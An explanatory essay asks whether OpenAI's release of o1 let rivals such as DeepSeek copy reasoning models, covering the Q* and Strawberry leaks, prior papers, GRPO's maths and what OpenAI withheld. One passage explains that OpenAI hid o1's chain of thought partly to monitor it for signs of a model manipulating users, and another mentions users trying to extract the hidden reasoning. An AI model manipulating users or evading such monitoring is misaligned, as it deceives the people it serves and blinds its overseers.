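# Did releasing o1 make it copyable, and would rivals copy an AI advance that a lab kept internal?

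## What a release tells rivals

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of roughly the same ability, and let anyone download it. OpenAI had published very little about how it trained o1, so DeepSeek did not build R1 by following OpenAI's instructions.

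Releasing o1 may have made it possible to copy, by proving that the approach worked and letting everyone see how the model behaved. Or rivals may already have been close, and would have built such models at about the same time anyway. If copying depends on release, the fast copying of o1 is a poor guide to how long a lab could keep an advance that it never releases. A lab could use a new model or training method, perhaps one that its own AI systems had found, only for its own research, and rivals would then see nothing to copy.

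### Terms

Developers make a reasoning model in stages. They first train a neural network on large amounts of text to produce a base model, which can continue almost any passage but tends to ramble and often fails to stop. Further training enables it to hold a conversation or work through a problem.

A model's chain of thought is the intermediate steps it writes before its answer, whether or not the user sees them. The idea is older than o1. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, a blog essay from June 2026, traces it to January 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked examples into a prompt. The model then wrote out its own steps and scored much higher on maths problems. A few months later, another group got a similar effect by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question.

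Those models reasoned at length because they were prompted to, whereas o1 did so because of a kind of training later called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known results or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), a newsletter article written the day after R1 appeared, reports that DeepSeek ran thousands of these updates and that the model's answers grew longer as training went on. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* calls models that skip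 this stage "conventional" and includes OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 among them.

Distillation is a cheaper way to get some of the same ability. A developer collects the outputs of one model, usually a stronger one, and trains another model to reproduce them. If the outputs include the chain of thought, the second model can learn the reasoning as well as the answers. DeepSeek did this with R1's outputs to improve several smaller models. R1 and those smaller models have open weights, meaning DeepSeek published their parameters and anyone can download, run and retrain them. OpenAI has not published o1's parameters.

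### What a release gives away

A release shows rivals, most plainly, that the advance is possible. This knowledge doesn't include how to achieve it, but it helps a lab choose where to put its limited chips and staff when many projects may fail. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in December 2024 that copying something known to work is relatively easy. He made a similar point in *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), an interview at a conference held by the payments company Stripe. When Collison asked why AI models had suddenly become good at coding, Altman said that OpenAI, too, had wondered why several developers crossed the threshold at the same time. He listed better reasoning, more data and feedback from users, and added that "once you know something's possible, it's much easier to go do it". Altman has reason to credit the pioneer, since rivals were copying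 his company. In the later remark, he also gave feasibility as only one of several causes, and the others could have brought rivals to the same point unaided.

A release also narrows the range of methods that rivals need to consider. OpenAI had said that it used reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, and it showed charts in which o1's scores rose as the model spent more computing power on an answer. These disclosures left the mechanism unclear. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained the model on step-by-step reasoning written by people. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, weighed four hypotheses. Interconnects at first thought that o1 earned rewards for each step in training and then searched among possible steps while answering. It reconsidered that reading in *OpenAI's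 o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, and by the time R1 came out it had concluded that explicit search played little part and that o1's habits came from a great deal of reinforcement learning. A rival lab working from the same launch material in September could easily have started building the wrong kind of system.

Rivals could also learn from the model's behaviour. Anyone with access could give o1 competition problems, watch it pause for a dozen seconds and see which ones it now got right. Developers could also count the hidden reasoning tokens, the word fragments the model produced while thinking, because OpenAI billed for them. This gave rival teams a target and some idea of how much thinking a given improvement required.

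A model on sale also produces text that rivals can train on. OpenAI hid the most useful part of that text, o1's chain of thought, but paying users could still see the final answers. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* recounts that the company gave user experience, competitive advantage and safety monitoring as its reasons, and that outside readers mostly took competition to be the real one. OpenAI was still working on the problem two years later. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, dated 20 November 2026, describes a mix of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement, and measures how well OpenAI's models resist attempts to extract their reasoning.

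A release also puts commercial pressure on rivals, which carries no technical information but can change when their models appear. A company with a half-finished reasoning model, or a finished one that it saw no market for, has a reason to ship once a competitor is selling one. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, and Interconnects suspected that the price partly reflected its being "the only model in town". DeepSeek then charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, about one twenty-seventh as much, which put pressure on OpenAI in turn. *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (Goldman, 2025) described the shock at a model that rivalled o1 while its maker claimed far lower development costs and far fewer Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's shares fell.

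Rivals get the method itself only from a publication. DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that lets others build on the model and train on its outputs. It also published a technical report that described the stages of training and the rules for rewards. Until then, Interconnects wrote, the field had no founding paper on reasoning models and outsiders were "staring at potentially misleading blog posts". DeepSeek still withheld some information, including its training data and the details of its reinforcement learning infrastructure.

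### Release as the trigger

The case that o1's release prompted rivals to follow rests on how much harder it is to commit to an idea than to have one. By mid-2024 many researchers knew that reinforcement learning might improve reasoning, but it was one of many ideas that might work. None of OpenAI's main rivals had yet released a model trained that way at scale. Within about five and a half months of o1's release, nearly all of them had. DeepSeek previewed R1 on 20 November 2024, and the Chinese company Alibaba released QwQ the same month. Google followed in December with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as the full R1, and xAI and Anthropic released their models in February 2025.

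In the podcast interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, describes someone who left OpenAI for a competing lab after the discovery but before the announcement. This person knew about the work, called Strawberry inside OpenAI, and thought the company was overestimating its importance. When o1 came out, the person's new colleagues treated it as a very big deal, and the lab changed its whole research agenda. If Brown is right, having an employee who already knew about the work made no difference to the lab, and only the public result convinced it. But the story is second-hand and concerns one unnamed lab. Brown also has a stake in o1's importance, and he doesn't say how much related work the lab had already done.

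*Keeping up with the GPTs*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, uses the term "four minute mile" effects for what happens when one lab's breakthrough shows other labs that they can do it too, and they pour effort into reimplementing it. Its examples are o1 and AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. Bannister's run may have shown Landy that it was possible, but Landy had already come within three seconds of the mark several times and may have been about to break it anyway. The same two explanations are possible when one AI lab matches another's breakthrough.

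In an exchange in June 2026, one side called it "crazy" that OpenAI had described the principles of o1 at all. The other replied that rivals already had the ingredients, and that parallel invention, in which two groups reach the same result independently, is common. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* lists what was public by August 2024. Researchers had trained models on their own correct solutions, built reward models that graded each step, and measured how much extra computing at answer time improved accuracy. The essay argues that someone still had to assemble the parts into a product and train it at scale. This leaves plenty of room for the trigger explanation, since a lab hesitates to train at scale until it expects success.

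The complaint and the reply also concern different decisions. If OpenAI had sold o1 without explaining its principles, rivals would still have had proof that such a model was possible, a model to study and customers to win back. They would have had none of these if OpenAI had kept o1 in-house.

### What each explanation predicts

A little notation shows why the 130 days cannot settle the matter. Let *B* be the time that a rival needs to build a comparable model once it has seen the release. Let *P* be the time, counted from the same day, that it would have needed if no release had ever come. The rival arrives by whichever route is quicker:

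observed delay after release = min(*B*, *P*)

For DeepSeek the minimum was 130 days. If *P* was also about 130 days, the release made no difference. If *P* was two years, the release saved DeepSeek about 20 months. A lab deciding whether to stay silent needs to know *P*, but the dates give only a lower bound on it. Earlier progress by a rival shortens both *B* and *P*, so both explanations can be partly true. DeepSeek may have been close enough to copy quickly and still have needed the release. The copying lag, from the day a lab first has a capability to the day a rival matches it, is longer than 130 days because OpenAI had the method before it released the model.

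If o1's release prompted rivals' work on reasoning models, their serious projects should begin, or grow sharply, soon after 12 September 2024. If rivals were already close, those projects should show up earlier, in papers, hiring and training runs, and some rivals should finish too soon after o1 to have started from it. The cluster of launch dates does not show which explanation is right, because launches could cluster if rivals were reacting to o1, if they were drawing on the same published ideas, or if no company wanted to be the last without a reasoning model.

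The explanations also differ on which lab should have followed o1 first. Every lab saw o1 on the same day, so if the release mattered most, the lead should have gone to the lab that could change course fastest, given a strong base model and engineers able to run reinforcement learning on it. If earlier progress mattered more, the labs with the deepest prior research should have led. DeepSeek fits both explanations, because it had a strong base model, V3, and trained R1 with a reinforcement learning algorithm it had introduced in earlier work on maths. Google's timing is harder to explain if rivals were already close. Its researchers had worked on step-by-step prompting, grading intermediate steps and using extra computing at answer time, yet its reasoning model came out a month after DeepSeek's preview, though a large company may finish a model well before releasing it.

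The two explanations differ most about an advance that a lab uses internally but doesn't sell, publish or announce. If rivals are already close, secrecy gains the lab little, because they would get there anyway. If rivals depend on a release, secrecy denies them evidence that the advance is feasible, a direction to follow, behaviour and outputs to study, and commercial pressure to catch up. They then stay behind until one of them gambles on the idea unprompted or word gets out. Epoch AI points out that word can spread through gossip among researchers and through people who change jobs, though Brown's story suggests that such knowledge may not prompt a lab to act the way a public result does. OpenAI has kept a major model quiet for months; Altman told Collison that it finished training GPT-4 about eight months before releasing it, and that almost no one outside the company knew. He recalled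 that, without outside reactions, people at OpenAI sometimes asked whether they had just worked each other up.

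## November 2023 to September 2024: OpenAI's unreleased reasoning work and what others had published

For most of a year, OpenAI had strong evidence that its method worked but sold no product that used it. Outsiders knew only a code name and a few vague claims. This period is the closest example of how rivals behave when a lab keeps a reasoning model internal.

### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers had been trying for years to get models to reason. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown recalls a meal with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever in late 2021, before Brown joined the company. Brown expected a general method of reasoning to take a long time to find, but Sutskever thought it might not be that hard. Brown later learned that Sutskever and others at OpenAI had already been working on reinforcement learning for this purpose, with some success.

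Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on a team called MathGen, which taught models to solve problems from high-school maths competitions. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he says that the researchers had built several special-purpose maths systems, and that one model trained with the new method and a number of fixes then outscored them all. Its chain of thought also looked different. When the model got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong, went back and tried another path. Lightman had doubted that a model which only predicts the next word fragment would ever do this. Brown adds that he and his colleagues had long discussed how to build in such backtracking. They then tried just letting the model think for longer, as a baseline, and the backtracking appeared without anyone designing it.

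Neither man dates the moment in that interview, but in the later one Brown places it in October or November 2023, when he became convinced there were "very conclusive signs of life", though he also calls the progress gradual. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* also puts the breakthrough in 2023. It describes a combination of language models, reinforcement learning and extra computing power used while answering, none of which was new.

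OpenAI still had to turn a promising result into a product. Computing power was scarce, so any chips for the new work had to come from other projects. Brown says staff argued over how important the result was and whether it would carry over to other tasks. According to TechCrunch, the company set up a team under the researcher Daniel Selsam soon after the breakthrough to take the work further, and this team later became part of the larger o1 project.

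OpenAI released o1-preview between nine and a half and eleven and a half months after Brown's date. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1-preview, or about 14 to 16 months after Brown's date. The longer figure overstates the copying lag for a model as good as o1, because OpenAI had only early results in autumn 2023. OpenAI hasn't disclosed when it first had a model of o1's ability.

### What the press reported

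News of the work leaked almost at once. On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Altman, two outlets reported a breakthrough that staff called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). The Information reported that the breakthrough had let senior researchers build a model that could solve maths problems it hadn't seen before. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) quoted an anonymous source who said that the model, given "vast computing resources", could solve certain problems at the level of grade-school students, and that this had made researchers very optimistic. Two sources also told Reuters of a letter in which staff warned the board that the discovery could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. Altman later called the story an "unfortunate leak" and declined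 to discuss it, which The Decoder took as indirect confirmation that the project existed.

The only measure of ability in these reports was unimpressive, because OpenAI had already reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems. If Q* mattered, it was probably because of how the model had learned or how quickly its scores were rising, and the press reported nothing about either. A research director at a rival lab who believed the stories would have had little reason to move chips onto a similar project.

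Outsiders tried to work out the method from the name Q\*. Q is the usual symbol in reinforcement learning for the expected value of an action, and A\* is a classic algorithm for finding a path through a graph. Lambert (2023), in *The Q\* hypothesis*, first guessed that the method merged the two, then settled on a more detailed scheme. In it, the model would branch into a tree of possible reasoning steps, a second model would score every step, and the developer would train on the scored trees. He thought this "much smaller of a leap than people believe". Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* proposed a similar design, modelled on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that searched through possible moves to beat a champion at the board game Go. The article cited some public evidence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had said in October 2023 that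 creative problem-solving would require search, and OpenAI had hired Brown, whose poker programs relied on it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, guessed that Q\* was OpenAI's attempt at planning and that the company had hired Brown to work on it.

These readers were right that OpenAI was applying reinforcement learning to step-by-step maths. But they expected complex systems around the model, whereas Brown describes a simple approach that produced backtracking by itself. Even after o1 came out, Lambert was still guessing that it used search and step-by-step scoring. A rival that had acted on the best public analysis of Q* might have spent months building a tree search.

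The next substantial leak came in July 2024. Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) drew on an internal document and several sources, and reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q*. It gave rivals much more to go on:

- Strawberry involved a specialised form of post-training, the further training that a base model receives.
- One source compared it to the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, a method that Stanford researchers published in 2022. In STaR a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, the developer keeps the attempts that reach the right answer and trains the model on them, and the cycle repeats.
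- Two people had seen demonstrations earlier in the year in which Q* answered hard science and maths questions that no model then on sale could answer.
- OpenAI wanted the models to browse the web on their own and carry out long research tasks, and it had been hinting to developers that a release was near.

In an updated version of the story, reporters Tong and Paul added that an OpenAI system had scored over 90% in internal tests on MATH, a set of competition problems. They could not establish that the system was Strawberry. The document described what OpenAI hoped to do with the technology but not how it worked, which one source called a tightly kept secret even inside the company.

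The comparison with STaR was the most useful technical clue before the release, since it suggested training on the model's own successful reasoning. But it came only two months before o1, and it left out the scale of the training and the discovery that results kept improving as the model thought longer. Three days after the first Reuters story, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) pointed out that after eight months of talk about Q*, OpenAI had released no reasoning product, and that its latest release was GPT-4o, which handled text and images together. The Information later reported that OpenAI hoped to launch Strawberry that autumn and had also trained it on programming problems.

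### What researchers had already published

Rivals could learn more from research papers than from the leaks. OpenAI had published one of the most important, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al.), in May 2023. The researchers paid people to judge 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, and used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They then had a version of GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used the process reward model to choose one. It chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for a model trained to judge only final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The researchers deliberately left out the next stage, which was to use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

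In November 2022, DeepMind researchers made the first systematic comparison of the two kinds of grading. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* notes that people from that project later moved to OpenAI.

Paying people to mark every step is expensive. In *Math-Shepherd* (December 2023), Peiyi Wang and colleagues from Peking University, DeepSeek and elsewhere automated the marking. Their program had a language model finish the solution several times from a given step, and counted the step as good if the model could still reach the known answer. Using these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model they had already trained on maths, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

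In January 2024, Trung Quoc Luong and colleagues at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, published *ReFT: Reasoning with Reinforced Fine-Tuning*. They first trained a model briefly on worked solutions, then had it practise on the same problems. The second stage was essentially reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, though they didn't call it that. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code Llama improved from about 44% with worked solutions alone to about 53%. The paper came out eight months before o1, but the model was small and the problems were fairly easy.

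DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* followed in February 2024. Zhihong Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens of maths-related text and then taught it to follow instructions, which brought it to 46.8% on MATH. Reinforcement learning raised this to 51.7%, close to the scores of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra at the time. DeepSeek later trained R1 with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that the paper introduced.

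*Quiet-STaR*, published in March 2024 by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, several of them at Stanford, extended STaR beyond problems with known answers. The model wrote a short hidden thought after every token of ordinary text, and training favoured thoughts that helped it predict the following text. Without training on maths problems, Mistral-7B improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K. Both scores were very low, but the work suggested that a model could learn from almost any text to think before it wrote.

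In August 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley and Google DeepMind studied the other half of the o1 idea, which was spending more computing power on each answer. They compared searching among candidate steps, guided by a process reward model, with having the language model revise its own answer repeatedly. Which method worked better depended on the problem's difficulty, and choosing between them on that basis matched the results of sampling many answers and keeping the best one, with about a quarter of the computing power. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, spending more computing power per answer let it beat a model 14 times its size for the same total computing power. On the hardest problems, it was better to put that computing power into a bigger model.

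None of these papers showed a large model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length and kept improving with more training and thinking time.

### How GRPO works

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation. Reinforcement learning needs a way to judge whether an attempt was better or worse than expected. The usual algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trained a second network to predict how well an attempt would go. This network was often as large as the language model and used a lot of memory. Shao and colleagues removed it and instead had the model answer the same question many times, comparing each answer with the rest of the group.

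Suppose the model writes *G* answers to one question, and answer *i* earns the reward *rᵢ*. Its advantage, *Aᵢ*, is the distance of its reward from the group's mean, measured in standard deviations:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r₁*, …, *r_G*)) / std(*r₁*, …, *r_G*)

If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token of the two right answers more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely, with each right answer given about three times the weight of a wrong one.

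GRPO limits how far the model can move in one update. For each token in an answer, let *ρ* be the probability that the updated model gives to the token, divided by the probability that the model gave to it when it wrote the answer. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the tokens in each answer and then over the group:

min(*ρAᵢ*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*Aᵢ*) − *βD*

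The clip function keeps *ρ* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. If *ε* is 0.2, a common setting, then once a token in a right answer has become 20% more likely, raising its probability again doesn't increase the objective any further in that update. The term *D* measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from those of a reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek set *β* to 0.04 and sampled 64 answers to each question. Its rewards came from a trained reward model, so they were less clear-cut than the ones and zeros in the example.

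If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a kind of problem 25% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting at least one of eight answers right. With a success rate of 1%, the chance is only about 8%, or 47% with DeepSeek's 64 answers. GRPO therefore works best on problems that the base model can already solve sometimes.

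The *DeepSeekMath* results also gave readers a reason to doubt that the method would go far. Reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer right more often, but it did not improve the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. Shao and colleagues concluded that the training had brought out correct answers the model could already produce, without adding to its underlying ability. They also got somewhat better results from rewarding individual steps than from rewarding whole answers, which favoured the more complicated method that many outsiders expected OpenAI to have used.

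### What the 295 days show

Fortune (2024) covered the launch of o1 on 12 September 2024, 295 days after the first Q* reports. In that time no rival put a reasoning model on sale, although rivals knew that OpenAI had something and could read most of the relevant research. Only 69 days after o1 came out, DeepSeek previewed R1. The contrast favours the view that a working product led rivals to develop reasoning models when rumours and papers had not. It also fits Brown's story of the employee who left for a rival lab.

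The 364 days between the first reports of Q* and DeepSeek's preview are weaker evidence than they look, because OpenAI also needed most of that time to release a product. A rival that started work on the day of the first reports and moved at OpenAI's pace would have had a product between September and November 2024. DeepSeek may have started in response to Q*, or it may have already been on this course and ignored the rumours. The dates alone are compatible with either explanation.

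The second possibility has some support. *Math-Shepherd* appeared 22 days after the Q* reports, too soon for its authors to have planned, run and written up the experiments in response. Wang was also an author of *DeepSeekMath*, which used the *Math-Shepherd* method to build its reward model. So DeepSeek was involved in reinforcement learning for maths before the leak, for its own reasons. Other labs may have had work that they didn't publish. In November 2023 Lambert passed on a rumour that at least one large developer was using AI feedback or step-by-step grading to build a data set as big as those used for initial training. Reuters reported in July 2024 that Google, Meta and Microsoft were experimenting with ways to improve reasoning. The lack of a rival product is weak evidence of how far such projects had got.

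Rivals' base models may also have held them back. Brown argues that extra thinking would have done almost nothing for a model as weak as GPT-2, and the arithmetic of GRPO shows one reason why. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in 2022. Most of its competitors had nothing comparable until 2024, when Google released Gemini Ultra and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Even a lab that fully understood the Q* reports in November 2023 might have had to wait until it had a better base model. If so, part of the 295-day delay was due to rivals' weaker base models rather than OpenAI's silence about its method.

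Given these papers, rivals probably didn't need o1 to get the idea, but the papers gave them little reason to spend heavily on it. The published gains were mostly between four and ten percentage points on small models, and Shao and colleagues had questioned whether the training added any new ability. OpenAI's staff, who had far better evidence, argued over the same question.

OpenAI was also preparing a product in these months. By July 2024 it had been hinting at one to developers, and at least two outsiders or former insiders had described its demonstrations to reporters. A lab that wanted a reasoning model only for its own research would have had no customers to prepare, so its rivals might have learned even less than OpenAI's did.

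## September 2024: what o1 showed and what OpenAI withheld

On the day it released o1-preview, OpenAI published a blog post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), with results for both o1-preview and a stronger model, o1. Paying ChatGPT users and some developers could try o1-preview immediately. OpenAI was still making o1 easier to use, so outsiders learned its scores before they could test it.

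### The scores

OpenAI compared both models with GPT-4o, its existing flagship. AIME is a 15-question exam for America's best high-school maths students. GPQA Diamond consists of hard physics, chemistry and biology questions, which OpenAI also gave to people with PhDs. Codeforces hosts programming contests and rates entrants on a chess-style scale. MMLU covers 57 subjects.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
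|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MATH, one attempt | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| MMLU, one attempt | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The AIME gain was far larger than the four to ten points that reinforcement learning had typically added in published work. A rival could also tell that the gain came from training, because taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by only four points. Sampling more answers from a similar model would therefore not match o1. The gap between o1-preview and o1 suggested that the method still had room to improve.

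o1's gains were largest in work with long calculations and checkable answers, a sign to rivals that OpenAI may have rewarded the model for getting answers right. o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points on GPQA's physics questions but by less than eight on its biology questions. Human judges strongly preferred o1-preview's answers in maths, coding and data analysis, though not on some language tasks.

o1 scored 74% on AIME with one attempt per problem, so most of its lead over GPT-4o did not depend on ranking many attempts. But a reader who already expected o1 to rely on search could take some of OpenAI's other results as confirmation. o1's AIME score rose to 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts at each problem and ranked them with a "learned scoring function". OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for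 school students. That system wrote many candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit, partly with a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, whereas choosing at random would have scored 156 on average.

### The two curves

Two charts plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the computing power used in reinforcement learning and the other against the computing power used while answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. These charts may have mattered more than the scores to a research director allocating a budget, because a rising curve suggests that a bigger run will do better, while a high score shows only that one run succeeded. The training curve also weakened a reason to doubt that more reinforcement learning would keep helping. *DeepSeekMath* had suggested that reinforcement learning only brought out answers a model could already give, in which case its benefits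 should have levelled off fairly soon.

Noam Brown says in the Sequoia Capital interview that he had wondered whether outsiders would see why the thinking-time curve mattered, and was surprised by how many did. He and his colleagues wanted people to understand where the method was heading more than what o1-preview could do.

The charts did not reveal how much computing power OpenAI had used. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, written after OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, had no figure for o1's reasoning training. From a later OpenAI chart, Epoch AI could infer only that o3 had used about ten times as much. Rivals therefore knew that more computing power would help, but not how much they would need before seeing a result.

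### The description of the training

OpenAI wrote that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and called the process "highly data-efficient". It said o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and change its approach when stuck.

In *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a set of lecture slides from that autumn, Rush and Ritter interpreted the description part by part. They took reinforcement learning to suggest problems with checkable answers, the mention of the chain of thought to suggest that the extra thinking took place in a single stream of text, and "data-efficient" to suggest a limited set of problems.

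Chinese readers had a similar analysis within 11 days. Qingke Lab's *万字长文推演OpenAI o1 self-play RL 技术路线* (2024), a long essay on how o1 might work, called OpenAI's sentence about the two curves crucial but uninformative. It still concluded that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning without human feedback and that training on example solutions was no longer enough. It also repeated a rumour that the model had improved through self-play, in which a program learns by competing against itself.

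### The printed chains of thought

OpenAI published o1-preview's full chain of thought on several problems, including a crossword, a chemistry calculation and a cipher. In the cipher problem, the model is told that a line of scrambled letters stands for "Think step by step" and has to decode a second line. OpenAI also published the attempt by GPT-4o, which split the text into words and then asked for more rules.

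The chain of thought that OpenAI published for o1-preview runs to several hundred short lines. In it, the model decodes a message that there are three Rs in "strawberry". It works out that the coded words are twice as long as the real ones. It tries every other letter, considers an anagram, and adds the alphabet positions of a pair of letters, which gives the wrong result. Then it tries averaging the positions. The letter *o* is 15th and *y* is 25th, so *oy* gives 20, which is *T*. The rule works for the other pairs too. Near the end, the model miscounts the last word as 22 letters and repeatedly fails to divide it into 11 pairs, until it numbers the letters one by one and finds 20.

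A rival could infer a good deal from this. The text still contained the failed attempts, whereas a program that searched a tree of steps and discarded the bad branches would probably have left a tidier record. The model also recovered from its errors without outside help. Researchers now knew what to look for in their own experiments. Nathan Lambert reported in his newsletter, Interconnects, that when he and his colleagues ran reinforcement learning on their Tülu 3 model for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer. Before September 2024, a team might have dismissed this as a fault.

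### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI did not disclose which problems it had trained o1 on or how many, exactly what earned a reward, which algorithm it used, or how big the model was. It also withheld the details of its engineering. Hunter Lightman told Sequoia Capital that researchers who came from universities might once have been surprised by how many of OpenAI's problems were engineering problems. Brown added that even a simple idea takes a lot of work to scale up.

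ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary of o1's chain of thought, while developers using o1 through OpenAI's programming interface saw none of it. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, reports that OpenAI's documentation advised developers to allow about 25,000 tokens for reasoning. OpenAI also raised the maximum output from 16,384 tokens for GPT-4o to 32,768 for o1-preview and 65,536 for the smaller o1-mini. A rival could use these figures to estimate how long the hidden chains might be.

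Safety was the reason OpenAI explained most fully for hiding the chain of thought. It hoped to monitor the chain of thought for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. This would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI could not train it to keep them polite or within its policies. OpenAI did not want to show users a chain of thought without that training. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages, and said it had taught the model to repeat any useful ideas in its answer.

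The safety argument explains why OpenAI might hide raw thoughts from the public, but it is a weaker reason to hide them from developers testing their programs. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. Brown supported this reading when he told Sequoia Capital that the decision to hide the thoughts had not been contentious and was similar to not sharing a frontier model's weights. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, from September, reported that OpenAI was sending cease-and-desist emails to users who tried to make the model reveal its reasoning.

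Lambert also estimated in that article that fine-tuning on only thousands of examples can produce new behaviour, though he doubted that copied chains would be enough to reproduce o1. OpenAI had published a handful of chains, enough to show the style but far too few for such training. If OpenAI had shown customers the raw chains, a rival could have quickly collected thousands.

### How well outsiders reconstructed the method

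Lambert's September reconstruction of o1 shows how a well-informed reader could go wrong. He kept the search and step-by-step rewards from his Q* theory, and now thought that o1 wrote and scored several candidates for each step as it answered. He also thought the training had started from worked reasoning by highly skilled, expensive annotators. He inferred the parallel candidates partly from the price, since o1 was probably no bigger than GPT-4o and the high charge per token must therefore pay for extra work that users could not see. The thinking-time curve also seemed to him to need a setting that OpenAI could turn up, such as the number of candidates. An OpenAI representative had said that o1 was "a model" and "not a system", but Lambert warned that this description might be incomplete.

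OpenAI's choice of staff made his reading more plausible. OpenAI named the people who had built o1, and four of its 21 "foundational contributors" (Lightman, Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and Ilya Sutskever) had worked on *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the 2023 paper on grading each step. Brown, another of the 21, was known for his work on search in poker. Rivals could learn from the list whom they might try to hire, but it was a misleading clue to the method.

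Rush and Ritter were more cautious and set out four hypotheses, which they called "suspects".

| Hypothesis | How training would work | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains of thought, check the answers, train on the successful chains | Simple; had worked before | No evidence that it teaches a model to plan or correct itself; inefficient |
| Process rewards | Score steps to guide the sampling, then train on the chains that succeed | Guidance on steps had improved results | Perhaps not enough for planning; the scoring must fit into the same chain of thought |
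| Search, as in AlphaZero | Explore a tree of steps, then train both the model and its guide on the results | Had produced a major success in games | Complex and costly; OpenAI's comments pointed away from it |
| Learning to correct | Start from a failed chain, find a correction, train on the whole text | Explains the backtracking; needs only one model | Complex to train; little evidence |

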